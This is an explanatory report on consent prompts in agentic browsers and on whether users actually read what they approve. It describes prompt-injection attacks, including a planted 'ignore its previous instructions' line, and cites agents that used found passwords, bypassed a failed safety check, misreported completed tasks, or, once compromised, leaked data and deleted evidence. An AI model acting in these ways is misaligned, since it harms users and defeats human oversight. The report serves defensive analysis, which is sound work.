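# User consent prompts for AI agents and their limits as a safeguard

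## What is a consent prompt, and what should it prevent?

An AI agent is an AI model that takes actions through software, such as clicking, typing or sending, as well as producing text. An agentic browser is a web browser or browser extension in which an agent can read pages and act on them for the user. Examples include Google's Chrome with Gemini, Microsoft's Edge with Copilot, Perplexity's Comet and Anthropic's extension, Claude in Chrome. OpenAI launched its own browser, Atlas, in October 2025. The following summer it discontinued Atlas and, as The Indian Express reported in *OpenAI to shut down ChatGPT Atlas browser*, moved the features into the ChatGPT app, a Chrome extension and a browser that runs on OpenAI's servers.

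A consent prompt is a message that stops an AI agent until the user allows or refuses a stated action or access. Developers use these prompts because agents can send messages, buy things and delete files, and the user cannot always undo the result. A running log of the agent's steps is not a consent prompt, because the agent keeps working while the user reads it. When an agent asks a clarifying question, such as "which of the two invoices?", it is requesting information rather than permission, though one message can do both.

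### Whose powers the agent holds

*The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) describes an agentic browser as repeating a loop until its task is done: the agent observes the current page, the model picks an action, and an executor program carries it out. Some agents look at screenshots and choose a position on the screen. Others receive the page as a numbered list of its buttons and fields and choose an item by number. In both designs, the page's content becomes input to the model that picks the next action.

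When a person signs in to a website, the site gives the browser a cookie, a small piece of data that identifies the session and is sent with every later request. When an agent clicks in that browser, the request carries the same cookie, so a mail service or bank treats the click as the account holder's own. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, tested seven agentic browsers by hand in January and February 2026, using web pages they had built for the purpose. In all seven, the agent could open pages as the signed-in user sees them. In some products, they write, the agent "becomes" the user. Google describes similar access in *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, its help page for the Chrome feature that carries out multi-step tasks. Google says the agent can reach every site the user can, including signed-in sites, and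 the user is responsible for what it does there, including unexpected purchases.

These powers come from the session, not the AI model. The same model in a remote browser, which runs on the company's servers, starts without the logins stored on the user's machine. When Google's assistant Gemini Spark works that way, the task stops at a sign-in page until the user steps in. A maker can also remove powers inside the user's own browser. Microsoft's *Considerations for Safe Agentic Browsing* (2025), which introduced a test version of Edge's agent, lists saved passwords, other form-fill data and downloads among the things the company had blocked the agent from using. Such limits are a form of isolation, and they hold whatever the agent or the user decides in the moment. Consent prompts cover the powers the agent still has.

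### Three causes of a harmful action

An agent may do harm because the request was unclear. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent*, for a product the company has since retired, warned users against open-ended requests such as "Check my email and handle everything." A request that looks precise can also be ambiguous. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked a coding agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel copies of a code project). The agent listed the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete them, but the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

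Better models will not close every such gap. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, argue that some of the missing information exists only in the user's head, such as which account is private, how much risk is acceptable, and who else relies on a file. They cite an experiment on software tasks in which agents that could ask for clarification succeeded up to 74% more often than agents that could not. Theirs is a position paper, but this argument is hard to fault, since no model has access to an intention that the user never expressed.

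An agent can also make mistakes when the request is clear. Google's list for Chrome includes clicking the wrong button, ordering the wrong quantity, completing a purchase without permission and reporting a task as done when it is not. For its coding agent, Anthropic separates honest mistakes, such as treating a shared resource as a test copy, from "overeager" behaviour, in which the agent understands the goal but goes further than the user would approve, for instance by using a password it happened to find. This section treats the two together because nobody is trying to cause harm in either case. Anthropic also includes a model that pursues a goal of its own, though it said when it introduced the feature that it had not seen this in practice. Its remedy in every case is to block the action.

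The remaining cause is an attack called prompt injection, which Roesner and Kohlbrenner define as happening when an agent misinterprets data as additional instructions. In indirect prompt injection, the instructions are in content that the agent reads, such as a web page or an email, and are meant to redirect it. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (2026) gives a mild example from GitHub, a site where programmers discuss faults in their code. A user asks the agent to post the comment "We are working on it" under a reported fault, but someone has written in the report that the agent should ignore its previous instructions and click a link. An agent that follows this text opens the link instead of carrying out the user's request.

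Text of this kind can appear almost anywhere. In *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, Parker (2025), writing for Chrome's security team, lists malicious sites, user reviews, and frames that show another site's content. Irshad and colleagues add a page's screen-reader labels, which most visitors never see. They class the agentic browser as a "confused deputy", an old computer security term for a program that someone with less authority tricks into misusing its own.

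Browser makers have wanted consent prompts to protect against both mistakes and attacks, as Parker says of Chrome's confirmations. OpenAI's *Operator System Card*, published in January 2025 for an early browser agent, listed both risks, and OpenAI's later card for a version of Operator built on its o3 model listed user confirmation as a safeguard against each. The January card also listed harmful tasks that the user requests. Consent prompts do little to prevent these, because they ask for approval from the person who wants the harm.

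How much a user can help prevent an unwanted action depends a lot on its cause. If the request was unclear, the user already knows what they meant and only needs to be asked. To catch a mistake by the agent, the user must compare the proposed action with something, perhaps a document that is not on the screen. A prompt injection is even harder to catch, because the user has to notice that an ordinary-looking action serves someone else, and may never have seen the text that caused it.

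### The forms consent takes

A one-time approval covers a single action. In Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, the button is labeled "Allow this action", and the agent asks again before its next action on the same site. Anthropic calls this the safest option.

A standing permission also covers later actions. The same guide describes an "Always allow actions on this site" option, which lets the agent take many actions there without asking, though it must still ask before a few, such as downloading a file or entering sensitive information. The user can withdraw the permission in the extension's settings. In Chrome, the user can grant a narrower permission that lets the agent sign in to a particular site through Google's password manager without revealing the password to the model. Wang and colleagues reviewed 21 agent products as of April 2026, most of them for programmers or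 businesses, and found some form of approval during the task in 15. Among those, the most common design was a choice between allow and deny that the product can remember.

The user can also approve a whole plan. Chrome's auto browse shows a plan, which the user checks before clicking "Start Task". In the older of its two side panels, Claude in Chrome lists the websites it will use and the approach it will take. After the user clicks "Approve plan", it works within those bounds and asks the user before using other sites or taking sensitive steps. Users usually approve a plan before the agent has opened the pages the task depends on, so hostile text on those pages has had no chance to shape the plan, but neither the user nor the agent knows yet what the pages contain.

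In a takeover, the user carries out the step themselves. Chrome may ask the user to take over to finalise a payment, accept terms of service or create an account. According to the technology site Notebookcheck, the agent in OpenAI's cloud browser currently stops at a login page and shows a form where the user types the username and password. Amazon similarly separates approval from takeover in Bedrock Agents, its service for businesses that build agents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that the service has one mechanism for a yes or no and another that returns control to a person who needs to change the details or add context.

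In a takeover, the user performs the action, so they don't have to judge someone else's description of it. However, the agent sometimes keeps its access afterwards. In ChatGPT agent, cookies persisted between sessions unless the user cleared them, so a user who took over to type a password also gave the agent something close to a standing permission, and no prompt had described it that way.

### The invoice and the form

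One task will serve as the example throughout. A user asks an agent to find a supplier's invoice in their email and enter its details in a form on the supplier's website, say to query a charge. The task is ordinary. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* suggests one of the same shape, tracking a package with information from a connected email account and a public tracking page. In both, the agent reads something private and then writes to a site that belongs to someone else. A prompt could appear at any of these steps:

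| Step | Reading or writing | What a prompt could ask |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Start the task | Neither yet | May the agent do this, on these sites? |
| 2. Open the mailbox | Reading | May it enter this signed-in account? |
| 3. Search for the supplier | Reading | May it see the senders and subjects of all matching messages? |
| 4. Open a message | Reading | May it read this one? |
| 5. Open or download the invoice | Reading; a download also writes a file | May it take this attachment? |
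| 6. Go to the supplier's website | Reading, though a web address can itself carry data out | Is this the right site? |
| 7. Sign in, if the site requires it | Writing | May it use a saved password, or will the user take over? |
| 8. Read the form | Reading | May it take in this page? |
| 9. Type the details into the fields | Writing | May these details go onto this page? |
| 10. Submit the form | Writing | May it send these contents to this recipient? |
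| 11. Read the page that comes back | Reading | Is the task over, or may the agent go further? |

All three causes of harm could arise in this small job. The supplier may have sent an invoice and then a corrected one, and the user did not say which to use. The agent may type the total without tax into the field for the total with tax. Or the email or form page may contain instructions to add something the user never meant to send. By step 10 the three cases can look alike, because in each the agent has completed the form and is about to submit it.

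### Four conditions

A consent prompt can prevent harm only if it appears, it shows what matters, the person judges what it shows, and their answer controls what the agent then does. These four conditions are this report's own way of organizing the evidence, not an industry standard.

A consent prompt has to appear before the harm occurs. Whether it does depends on its trigger, the rule or model judgment that determines when to ask, and the obvious trigger can come too late. Roesner and Kohlbrenner attacked Atlas with a hostile page whose form submitted itself once the agent had filled it in. If the supplier's form worked that way, a prompt tied to the "Submit" button at step 10 would never appear, and the only useful time to ask would be step 9.

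The prompt also has to show the details the user needs to judge the action. Irshad and colleagues observe that every confirmation rests on the unstated assumption that the dialog describes the action faithfully. "Submit this form?" is accurate but nearly useless to the user with the invoice, who needs to see the site's address, the contents of the fields, and anything in them that did not come from the invoice.

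The person then has to judge whether the action is a good one, which takes attention and enough knowledge. A browser that asked at every step in the table would interrupt the user eleven times over one invoice. Frequent prompts cause approval fatigue, the decline in attention that makes people approve repeated prompts without checking them.

The agent also has to follow the user's answer. If the user says yes, the agent should do only what they approved, such as sending these details to this site once. If the user says no, the agent should not carry out the action by any route. In one of Anthropic's coding incidents, an agent's command to release software failed a safety check, and the agent then tried again with an option that skipped the check. Similarly, an agent whose user refused to let it submit a form might email the details to the supplier instead.

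A prompt must meet every condition to prevent harm, so one that is good in most respects can still protect poorly. Suppose, for illustration, that the prompt appears in 90% of harmful cases, shows what matters in 90% of those, and meets each of the two remaining conditions at the same rate. It would then prevent the harm in about 66% of cases (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). This average is a fair guide for unclear requests and honest mistakes, but it overstates the protection against injections, because an attacker can look for the condition that fails most often and target it.

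## When do agentic browsers ask for permission?

Agentic browsers ask for permission when the agent arrives at a website or when it is about to do something there, such as pay, send a message or type a password. Most products do both, and most let users turn off some of the prompts. A prompt before an action can give the user more to judge than a prompt on arrival, but the software has to recognise the action in time. The makers' documents describe how a product should behave, and outside researchers have tested how closely some products follow their settings.

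### Chrome's auto browse

Chrome first asks for permission before the agent does anything, when the user reads the plan and clicks "Start Task". Parker describes three later points at which the agent should stop, each with a different mechanism.

Chrome requires a confirmation before the agent opens certain sensitive sites, such as those that handle banking transactions or personal medical information. It identifies them with a deterministic check that looks for the site on a list and uses no AI judgment. The check ignores what is written on the page, so a hostile page cannot use its text to prevent the prompt. The drawback is that a site such as a small clinic's patient portal triggers the prompt only if it is on the list, and Parker gives the list's categories but not its entries.

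Chrome also asks before Google Password Manager signs the agent in to a site. Ordinary code can probably handle this too, since every such sign-in goes through the manager. Users can delete approved sites from a settings list headed "Gemini can sign in for you". If the user is already signed in to a site, the agent needs no password and Chrome has no reason to show this prompt. The prompt therefore covers few sites for someone who stays signed in to their mail and usual shops.

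Parker writes that the agent "will try to pause" before a purchase, a payment, a message or another consequential step, and either get permission or ask the user to do the step. A list of web addresses can't determine when to pause, because a shop's order page may share an address with its basket. Button labels are also ambiguous, since "Continue" may complete a purchase on one site and only open another page of questions on the next. A model therefore has to interpret what the click will do, and it can be wrong. Parker likens this pause to Google's other safety classifiers (programs that sort cases into categories, with some errors) and says the company is still working on "edge cases and grey areas". The agent may complete a purchase without permission, and Google warns that it may also ask the user to take over a step it could have done itself. If the model relies on the page's own text,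 whoever wrote the page has some influence over its judgment.

Google's public wording has stayed cautious. At the launch in January 2026, 9to5Google (2026) reported that users had to press the buy or post button themselves. On its help page, Google now says it "aims to" ask before the agent sends communications, modifies the user's data, submits web forms or schedules events. Hindustan Times reported that when the feature reached India in October 2026, a Google product director promised confirmation before "some sensitive tasks".

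A user can turn off auto browse by switching off "Let Gemini browse for you". Google describes no setting that turns off the confirmations but keeps the agent running, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic both let users skip at least some prompts so the agent works faster. Gemini Spark gained access to the user's own Chrome in July 2026 under similar rules. According to *Gemini Spark now works with Chrome* (Sood, 2026), Spark uses signed-in accounts and saved credentials with the user's permission, and pauses for confirmation before a payment.

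### Edge's Browse with Copilot

Microsoft released a test version of Edge's agent, called Actions in Edge, in October 2025. Whether the agent asked for permission depended mainly on the website. In Balanced Mode, the default, it could use sites Microsoft had chosen without asking, but needed the user's approval for others. In Strict Mode, it needed the user's approval for every site.

Two more prompts depended on detection. In a relevance check, a second AI model looked for signs that the agent had drifted from its task, and Edge asked the user whether to continue if it found any. In Microsoft's sample prompt, the agent has paused because Wikipedia "might not be related to this action", and the user can continue or cancel. The agent also asked for permission when Edge detected a sensitive context. Microsoft's examples included email, banking and health, while Parker's examples for Chrome's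 list do not include email.

The preview needed no prompt like Chrome's sign-in request because the agent could not access form-fill data, including saved passwords. The agent also could not open Edge's settings pages, start programs outside the browser, use the file picker, or grant a website access to the camera. Blocking the settings pages protects the prompts themselves, because a web page cannot get the agent to loosen its own rules there.

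In March 2026, OnMSFT reported that Edge Canary, the browser's early test version, called the feature Auto Browse and offered a Light mode alongside Balanced and Strict. In Light mode, the browser presumably asks for permission least often. Users could find the three modes only by searching the settings. In May, Microsoft's *New in Edge for Business* (2026) announced a limited preview of agentic browsing for companies. The consumer product is now called Browse with Copilot, and Microsoft is rolling it out first to Microsoft 365 Premium subscribers in the United States.

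Microsoft's current help page mentions "enhanced security settings" that let users control Copilot's access to particular sites, and a list of sites Copilot must never visit, but it does not name the modes. A consent dialog explains the risks at first use. After that, Copilot asks for the user's "attention and supervision" before it buys an item, books a reservation, sends an email or deletes a calendar event. That list of actions is the main addition to the rules published for the preview. On higher-risk sites such as banking or email, Copilot asks the user to monitor its work or take control, and it may ask the user to approve a site that seems unrelated to the task.

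Copilot still cannot use autofill data or saved passwords, and Microsoft now also withholds wallet information. It can use cookies, so it is signed in wherever the user is. Users who want a logged-out agent have to delete their cookies or start with a new browser profile, which is clumsy.

A request for supervision is looser than a consent prompt because it asks the user only to watch. Microsoft does not explain what Copilot does if the user looks away.

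### OpenAI's browsers after Atlas

OpenAI closed its Atlas browser on 9 August 2026, the date Stan (2026) had reported a month earlier in *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser*. According to OpenAI, Atlas's agent used none of the browser's existing cookies in logged-out mode, so an agent redirected by hostile text would not have been logged in to the user's bank. The agent also paused on certain sensitive sites, such as those of financial institutions, to make sure the user was watching. ChatGPT agent had a similar "watch mode".

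The successors, the cloud browser and the browser inside the ChatGPT desktop app, each keep their own cookies, so both start logged out without a special mode. This separation lasts until the user signs in. In the cloud browser, the new session then persists for later tasks until it expires or the user clears it. The cloud browser's selling point is that a task continues after the user closes the computer, so instead of requiring the user to watch, it pauses when it needs an answer.

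OpenAI's agent asks for permission to use a website separately from permission to take a consequential action. For websites, the user chooses among "Always ask", which is the default; "Auto approve", in which ChatGPT reviews the address and asks only if it seems unsafe; and "Always allow", which OpenAI advises against. Choices for individual sites override the general setting. Consequential actions are those that are hard to reverse or create a financial, legal or similar commitment, such as a payment or a confirmed booking. The agent still asks before taking them on sites the user has allowed, and OpenAI describes no setting that turns this off. When the agent reaches a sign-in page, another model checks the request for signs of phishing before the user sees the form.

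According to OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*, ChatGPT asks before using a new website unless the user has already allowed that site or picked a more permissive setting. It may also ask before saving a file.

The Chrome extension gives up the separation by working in the user's own browser, on sites where they are already signed in. Prompts are again triggered by the website. According to the June 2026 version of *Codex Chrome extension*, OpenAI's guide to the extension, which is named after the company's coding agent, the agent asks before it interacts with each new host (the part of a web address like example.com). The user can allow the host for the current chat, always allow it, or decline. A separate setting, which OpenAI labels "Elevated Risk", turns off all website prompts.

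In October 2026 OpenAI extended the tool to anyone who uses Chrome. According to OKDIARIO's *ChatGPT ya puede controlar tus pestañas de Chrome*, the prompt now lets users give permission once, for the site or for all sites, or refuse. If that is right, a choice has moved since June from a settings page to the prompt, where a person who wants to get on with their task can make it with one click. The rules for browsing history are stricter. Under the June guide, the agent had to ask each time it wanted to use the history, and OpenAI offered no "always" option. According to the extension's store listing, the agent also asks before it moves files.

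Company administrators can set site rules that users cannot override, at least on OpenAI's Enterprise and Edu plans. But Digital Matters' *The ChatGPT Chrome Extension Now Acts on Your Tabs* (2026) notes that, according to OpenAI, these rules do not apply when ChatGPT controls the browser through Computer Use, its general ability to operate desktop programs.

OpenAI's June guide does not name submitting a form or sending a message as a trigger for a permission prompt. One of the company's sample requests suggests how users can add a stop where they want one. The request, which Rijo (2026) repeats in *ChatGPT gains control of Chrome tabs to fill forms and send messages*, is to fill in a registration form from an event brief "and stop before submitting." This instruction applies to only one task, and it offers less assurance than a rule in the browser's code because it works only if the model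 retains and follows it.

### Claude in Chrome

Anthropic lets the user choose how often Claude asks for permission. In Manual mode, Claude asks before each action. In the side panel of Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, the user can choose "Allow all for this website", "Allow this time only" or "Deny". In Auto mode, the default in that panel, an automated reviewer (a second AI model or classifier) allows or blocks each action in place of the user, who mostly hears from Claude when it is blocked. In Skip mode, Claude neither asks for permission nor checks its actions.

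The default has been moving away from prompts. Anthropic made Auto mode the default for its coding agent in August 2026. In October, it announced the same change for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans, in an update to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Someone who installs the extension today and keeps the default settings should see few prompts.

When a user has granted standing permission, Claude still asks before downloading files, entering sensitive information, or granting authorizations, and on certain websites it asks before every action. Administrators of Team and Enterprise plans can add lists of allowed and blocked sites, and users cannot override a block by granting permission.

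According to Anthropic's guide, sensitive entries require explicit permission "regardless of your permission mode", yet in Skip mode Claude "doesn't pause to ask". Both can't be literally true of the extension's prompts. Perhaps Anthropic has trained or instructed the model to ask for permission in conversation while the extension's own prompt stays off. If so, this requirement depends entirely on the model's judgment in Skip mode.

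Claude may not take some other actions even if the user approves them, including making purchases, creating accounts, handling card or identity data, trading investments and permanently deleting files or messages. Chrome hands many of these steps to the user. Anthropic's list of prohibited actions also includes "Completing instructions from emails or web content". Software can refuse a purchase once it recognises one, but following this rule requires the agent to tell a web page's instructions from its user's. An agent that could always do so would be immune to prompt injection, and no maker claims that.

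### Perplexity's Comet

Less is publicly documented about Comet, and most of what follows about its consumer prompts comes from second-hand accounts of a November 2025 update. According to AlternativeTo's *Perplexity Comet Assistant adds advanced multitasking and user permission controls* (2025), the assistant needs explicit approval before it clicks links, fills forms or extracts data. *Perplexity Introduces Enhanced Controls and Safeguards for Comet Assistant*, from the Institute of Chartered Accountants of India (ICAI), also lists logging in and completing purchases as actions that need approval.

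In Perplexity's *Managing Comet Assistant permissions*, Morales explains that company administrators can require the user's consent each time the assistant acts, or enable an "Always Allow" option that removes the confirmations. Administrators can also set each web domain to Browser Control, Read Only or No Access, which overrides the general setting. The assistant can therefore still act on a domain left on Browser Control even if the company has disabled it generally.

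TestingCatalog's *Comet update centralizes data controls with Privacy Snapshot* describes a panel on Comet's start page where individual users can change the assistant's access to browsing history, open tabs and particular sites.

### Reading and submitting

Comet's Read Only level is unusual because permission to use a website generally covers both reading it and acting on it in other products. OpenAI's extension partly separates the two. In Chat mode, ChatGPT reads the user's open tabs, and in Work mode it also clicks and types in them. Digital Matters rates reading as the lower risk but notes that whatever ChatGPT reads becomes part of the conversation. The agent can later copy it into a form or a message.

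Reading accounts for seven of the eleven steps in the invoice task, so makers have a practical reason to ask about it less. Permission to use a website therefore serves as permission to read the data on it. This works fairly well for a bank, where nearly all the data is sensitive, but badly for a mailbox. A user who approves the mail site gives the agent access to the supplier's invoice along with medical letters, password-reset links and private messages. None of the products described here documents a prompt for a single message or folder.

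Chrome aims to ask when the agent submits a web form, while Claude asks one step earlier, when it is about to enter sensitive information. Claude's prompt could therefore still come in time to stop Roesner and Kohlbrenner's self-submitting form, provided Claude recognises the information as sensitive. A supplier's invoice number, for example, might not count as sensitive.

### The invoice in two browsers

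Suppose the user is already signed in to both their email and the supplier's website, and has never used the agent on either. In Chrome, the user approves a plan at step 1. The agent then opens the mailbox, searches it, reads the messages and goes to the supplier's site. None of the triggers Google names clearly applies to these steps, unless its list of sensitive sites includes webmail. Chrome doesn't ask to use a saved password, because the user is already signed in. The next prompt should come at step 10, when the agent is about to submit the form. Only this second prompt can show what the agent has written.

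ChatGPT's Chrome extension asks for permission almost only at steps where Chrome doesn't. The user sees a prompt for the mail site at step 2, another at step 5 if the agent downloads the invoice, and one for the supplier's site at step 6. That last approval also covers filling in and submitting the form. No trigger in OpenAI's June guide would stop the agent at step 10, so the user would have to write "stop before submitting" in the request.

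The two designs catch different attacks. If an email tells the agent to take the invoice to a stranger's website, the extension has to ask about an address the user has never seen, which gives the user a fair chance to notice. Chrome may not ask until a form is ready to submit. If the hostile text is on the supplier's own page and asks for extra details, the extension does not need to prompt again, so only Chrome's prompt at step 10 could help.

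When the user repeats the task a month later, Chrome should show the same two prompts. If they chose to always allow both sites in ChatGPT, the extension may ask nothing, except perhaps about the download.

The table compares the products as of autumn 2026, except for Comet, which is shown as outside accounts described it in November 2025. "None named" means the maker's guide lists no such trigger, though the model may still prompt the user for permission.

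| Product | Arriving at a website | Signing in | Submitting a form or sending a message | Buying | What the user can loosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome auto browse | Asks on listed sites, such as banking and medical ones | Asks before using a saved password | Aims to ask | Tries to ask, or hands the step over | Saved-password permission, site by site |
| Edge, Browse with Copilot | May ask if the site seems unrelated; asks for monitoring or takeover on banking and email sites | Cannot use saved passwords | Asks for supervision before sending email; forms not named | Asks for supervision | Access to particular sites |
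| ChatGPT cloud browser | Asks for each new site | Stops for the user to sign in | Asks if the action is hard to reverse or binding | Asks | Website prompts |
| ChatGPT Chrome extension | Asks for each new site | None named; uses existing sign-ins | None named | None named | Website prompts |
| Claude in Chrome, Manual mode | Asks before each action | Asks before entering sensitive information | Asks before each action | Not allowed | Prompts for a chosen site, or the mode itself |
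| Claude in Chrome, Auto mode | Automated reviewer decides; some sites always need approval | Asks before entering sensitive information | Automated reviewer decides; asks before entering sensitive information | Not allowed | The mode itself |
| Comet | Asks before acting on the page | Asks | Asks before filling in a form | Asks | Confirmations, through "Always Allow" |

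## Do people read the prompts they approve?

People often approve prompts without reading them, at least when the agent is writing software and has already asked many times. Anthropic published the largest test of this in August 2026 to support the switch to Auto mode in its coding agent, Claude Code. The company was therefore comparing people with the automated reviewer it wanted them to use instead.

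### One dangerous command per session

A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They worked with an AI agent in a test environment that contained none of their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one consent prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

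Of the 1,053 testers, 143 refused, or 13.6%. The automated reviewer, a classifier, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic adds that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused 6 that the classifier allowed. The other cells of the comparison follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
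| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers refused 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, about 5%, so having a person check only the commands the classifier let through would have added little protection. These commands seem to have been harder for people to catch too, perhaps because they looked less alarming.

Testers also refused fewer dangerous commands later in a session, about 17% of those that came early and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people rather than tracking one person getting tired. Testers who approve quickly may also get through more prompts, which could explain part of the drop. The announcement does not explain how the vendor chose when to make the swap.

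More than four-fifths of the testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session approved it, even though they had not had much chance to tire of that session's prompts.

### What an approval rate can reveal

Anthropic also reports that in ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's consent prompts, which it takes as a sign that many of them click by reflex. It concedes that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, which greatly weakens the inference. If one prompt in a thousand proposed something harmful, the approval rate would barely differ between users who read every prompt and refused only the harmful ones (99.9%) and users who approved everything without reading (100%).

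On that assumption, 97% is lower than either user's rate. Most refusals must then have a reason other than danger, such as the developer wanting the job done another way.

The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. But a plan is a proposal for how to do the work, and a developer may reject one to change a detail. Disagreeing with a plan takes some reading, but the rejection rate is little evidence of whether the same people would notice a dangerous step.

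Many users have also arranged to see fewer prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets the agent run certain shell commands without asking, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as broad because a Python program can do almost anything its user can. It is unclear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with rules. At some point, about 62% had either clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands or used the mode that skips prompts, and 25% of interactive sessions start in that mode.

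These standing permissions show that many developers don't think the prompts are worth the interruption. Those developers weren't necessarily careless, since someone who runs the agent on an isolated machine may reasonably turn the prompts off.

### What earlier research on warnings found

The testers in Anthropic's experiment had little to lose, because the code was not theirs and the vendor was paying them to take part. Studies of browser warnings had the same problem, and their results suggest that low stakes make people more likely to click through. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) describes a 2007 study in which people saw a security warning while logging in to a bank's website. Of the 57 participants, 53% clicked through the warning. Among those who used their own passwords rather than role-playing with fake ones, only 36% did. In a later laboratory study, more than 40%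 of participants said the setting had influenced them to click through, either because they felt safe there or because they wanted to finish the task.

Akhawe and Felt used the reports that Chrome and Firefox send to their makers to count how people responded to more than 25 million warnings in their own browsers in May and June 2013. Users clicked through about a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings and about a quarter of Chrome's. Most users turned back, although laboratory studies had persuaded many security experts that users ignore warnings.

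They did less well with warnings about a site's certificate, the file a website uses to prove its identity. When the browser can't verify the certificate, an attacker may be impersonating the site, or the site's owner may have set it up badly. Users clicked through 33.0% of these warnings in Firefox and 70.2% in Chrome.

Users of both browsers overrode certificate warnings about three times as often as warnings about malicious sites. Certificate warnings were often false alarms, whereas the list of malicious sites that both browsers used was almost never wrong. Design may account for much of the gap between the browsers. Firefox required three clicks to get past a certificate warning and by default remembered the exception. Chrome required one click and showed the warning again on every visit, so a person who used the same badly configured site every day would have added a click-through to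 the count each time.

Whether a warning interrupts the user also matters. In an earlier experiment with 60 people, reviewed by Akhawe and Felt, simulated phishing emails fooled none of the participants who saw Firefox's interrupting warning, 45% of those who saw Internet Explorer's interrupting warning, and 90% of those who saw a passive one. This supports having an agent stop and ask for approval rather than just showing a log of its actions. The difference between the two browsers also shows that interrupting warnings can vary widely in effect.

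A consent prompt from an agent resembles a certificate warning more than a malware warning, because there is almost never anything wrong when it appears. It also resembles the dialogs people accept when they install software. *Trained to accept?* (Böhme and Köpsell, 2010) tested twelve variations of a consent dialog on 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. Polite wording, and buttons that made clear the choice was voluntary, lowered the share who agreed, the opposite of what social psychology had predicted. Böhme and Köpsell's explanation is that licence agreements had trained people to accept, so the more a dialog looked like one, the more blindly people agreed. If they are right, people may already have the habit of approving when they start using a new product.

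People also tend to overlook permission lists on phones. For *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 Android users and observed and interviewed another 25. In both groups, 17% paid attention to the list of permissions while installing an app. Only 3% of those surveyed correctly answered all three questions about what the permissions meant. A notable minority noticed the lists and understood them reasonably well, so the lists were of some use.

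This history suggests that Anthropic's testers would have refused more often on their own projects. But even if developers working on their own code refused four times as often as the testers did, they would still approve about 46% of the dangerous commands. Other features of the experiment probably made refusing easier than it is in ordinary work. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, and the commands were plainly dangerous, whereas an attacker would try to make a command look ordinary.

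Anthropic's commercial interest is a bigger problem for the comparison with its classifier than for the human result. The classifier is designed to block plainly dangerous commands, and the announcement does not report how often the classifier or the testers refused harmless ones during the study. A reviewer that blocked far too much would do well on a test made up only of dangerous commands.

Consent prompts may work better for consumers than for developers in some ways and worse in others. By Anthropic's account, developers face dozens or hundreds of these decisions a day, but each prompt contains a command they are trained to interpret. The person with the invoice should see only about two prompts in Chrome and has more to lose personally, but knows less about what can go wrong.

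### Watching a browser agent

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, built 16 mock websites for shopping, social media and video. Each contained one dark pattern, a design that manipulates people into a choice they would otherwise avoid, such as a pre-ticked box that agrees to share the user's data. The 22 participants, nearly all with university degrees, joined over Zoom and did not know that the study was about manipulation. Each participant did eight tasks alone and supervised OpenAI's browser agent, Operator, on the other eight by watching a recording that they could pause. Letting the recording play on counted as approval, and skipping the task counted as disagreement.

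On 10 of the 16 sites, people avoided the manipulation more often when supervising an agent than when working alone. They did worse as supervisors on two sites, and on the other four everyone avoided it both times. The paper's count is 14 because it includes those four.

Much of the improvement came from the agent. In an earlier phase, Operator had avoided 11 of the dark patterns by itself, and on those sites supervised runs had avoidance rates of at least 90%. On the other five, it had stopped to ask the user for confirmation. These five are the nearest thing in the study to a test of consent prompts, provided that the recordings matched the earlier runs:

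| Dark pattern | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when supervising |
|---|---|---|
| Bad default, such as a pre-ticked box | 33.3% | 80.0% |
| Trick question with confusing wording | 45.5% | 81.8% |
| Forced communication or disclosure | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Registration that only seems compulsory | 40.0% | 25.0% |
| Hidden information | 20.0% | 33.3% |

Supervisors did better on four of the five, and much better on the first two. On the other three, at least half of the supervisors still fell for the manipulation. Each percentage is based on about eleven people, so one person's choice changes it by around nine points.

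When Operator explicitly asked for approval, for example before placing an order, participants "almost always examined and confirmed" the action, according to Tang and colleagues. This is encouraging for consent prompts, but the paper gives no count, each person supervised only eight tasks, and a researcher was on the call. The purchases were also fictional, so participants could skip a task without losing anything they wanted, while someone who needs the goods may be slower to stop the agent.

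Between the explicit questions, supervisors tended to look only where the agent was looking. They reported noticing no dark pattern in 66% of cases, compared with 59% when they worked alone. After the agent had picked a product, one participant said, "I did not even see other ones." Thirteen said they had to guess why the agent had made a choice, and eight described switching between its written plan and its actions on the page. Edge's Copilot relies on this kind of watching when it asks for supervision.

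Users find it even harder to notice that someone else has taken control of the agent. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave each of 303 people recruited online three tasks to do with an agent that the researchers had compromised. In some tasks they hid instructions in documents, and in others they tampered with the agent's memory or tools. One agent ranked the wrong job candidate first. Another replied to an email with private information and then deleted the evidence. Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed anything unusual, and counted "unsure" as noticing.

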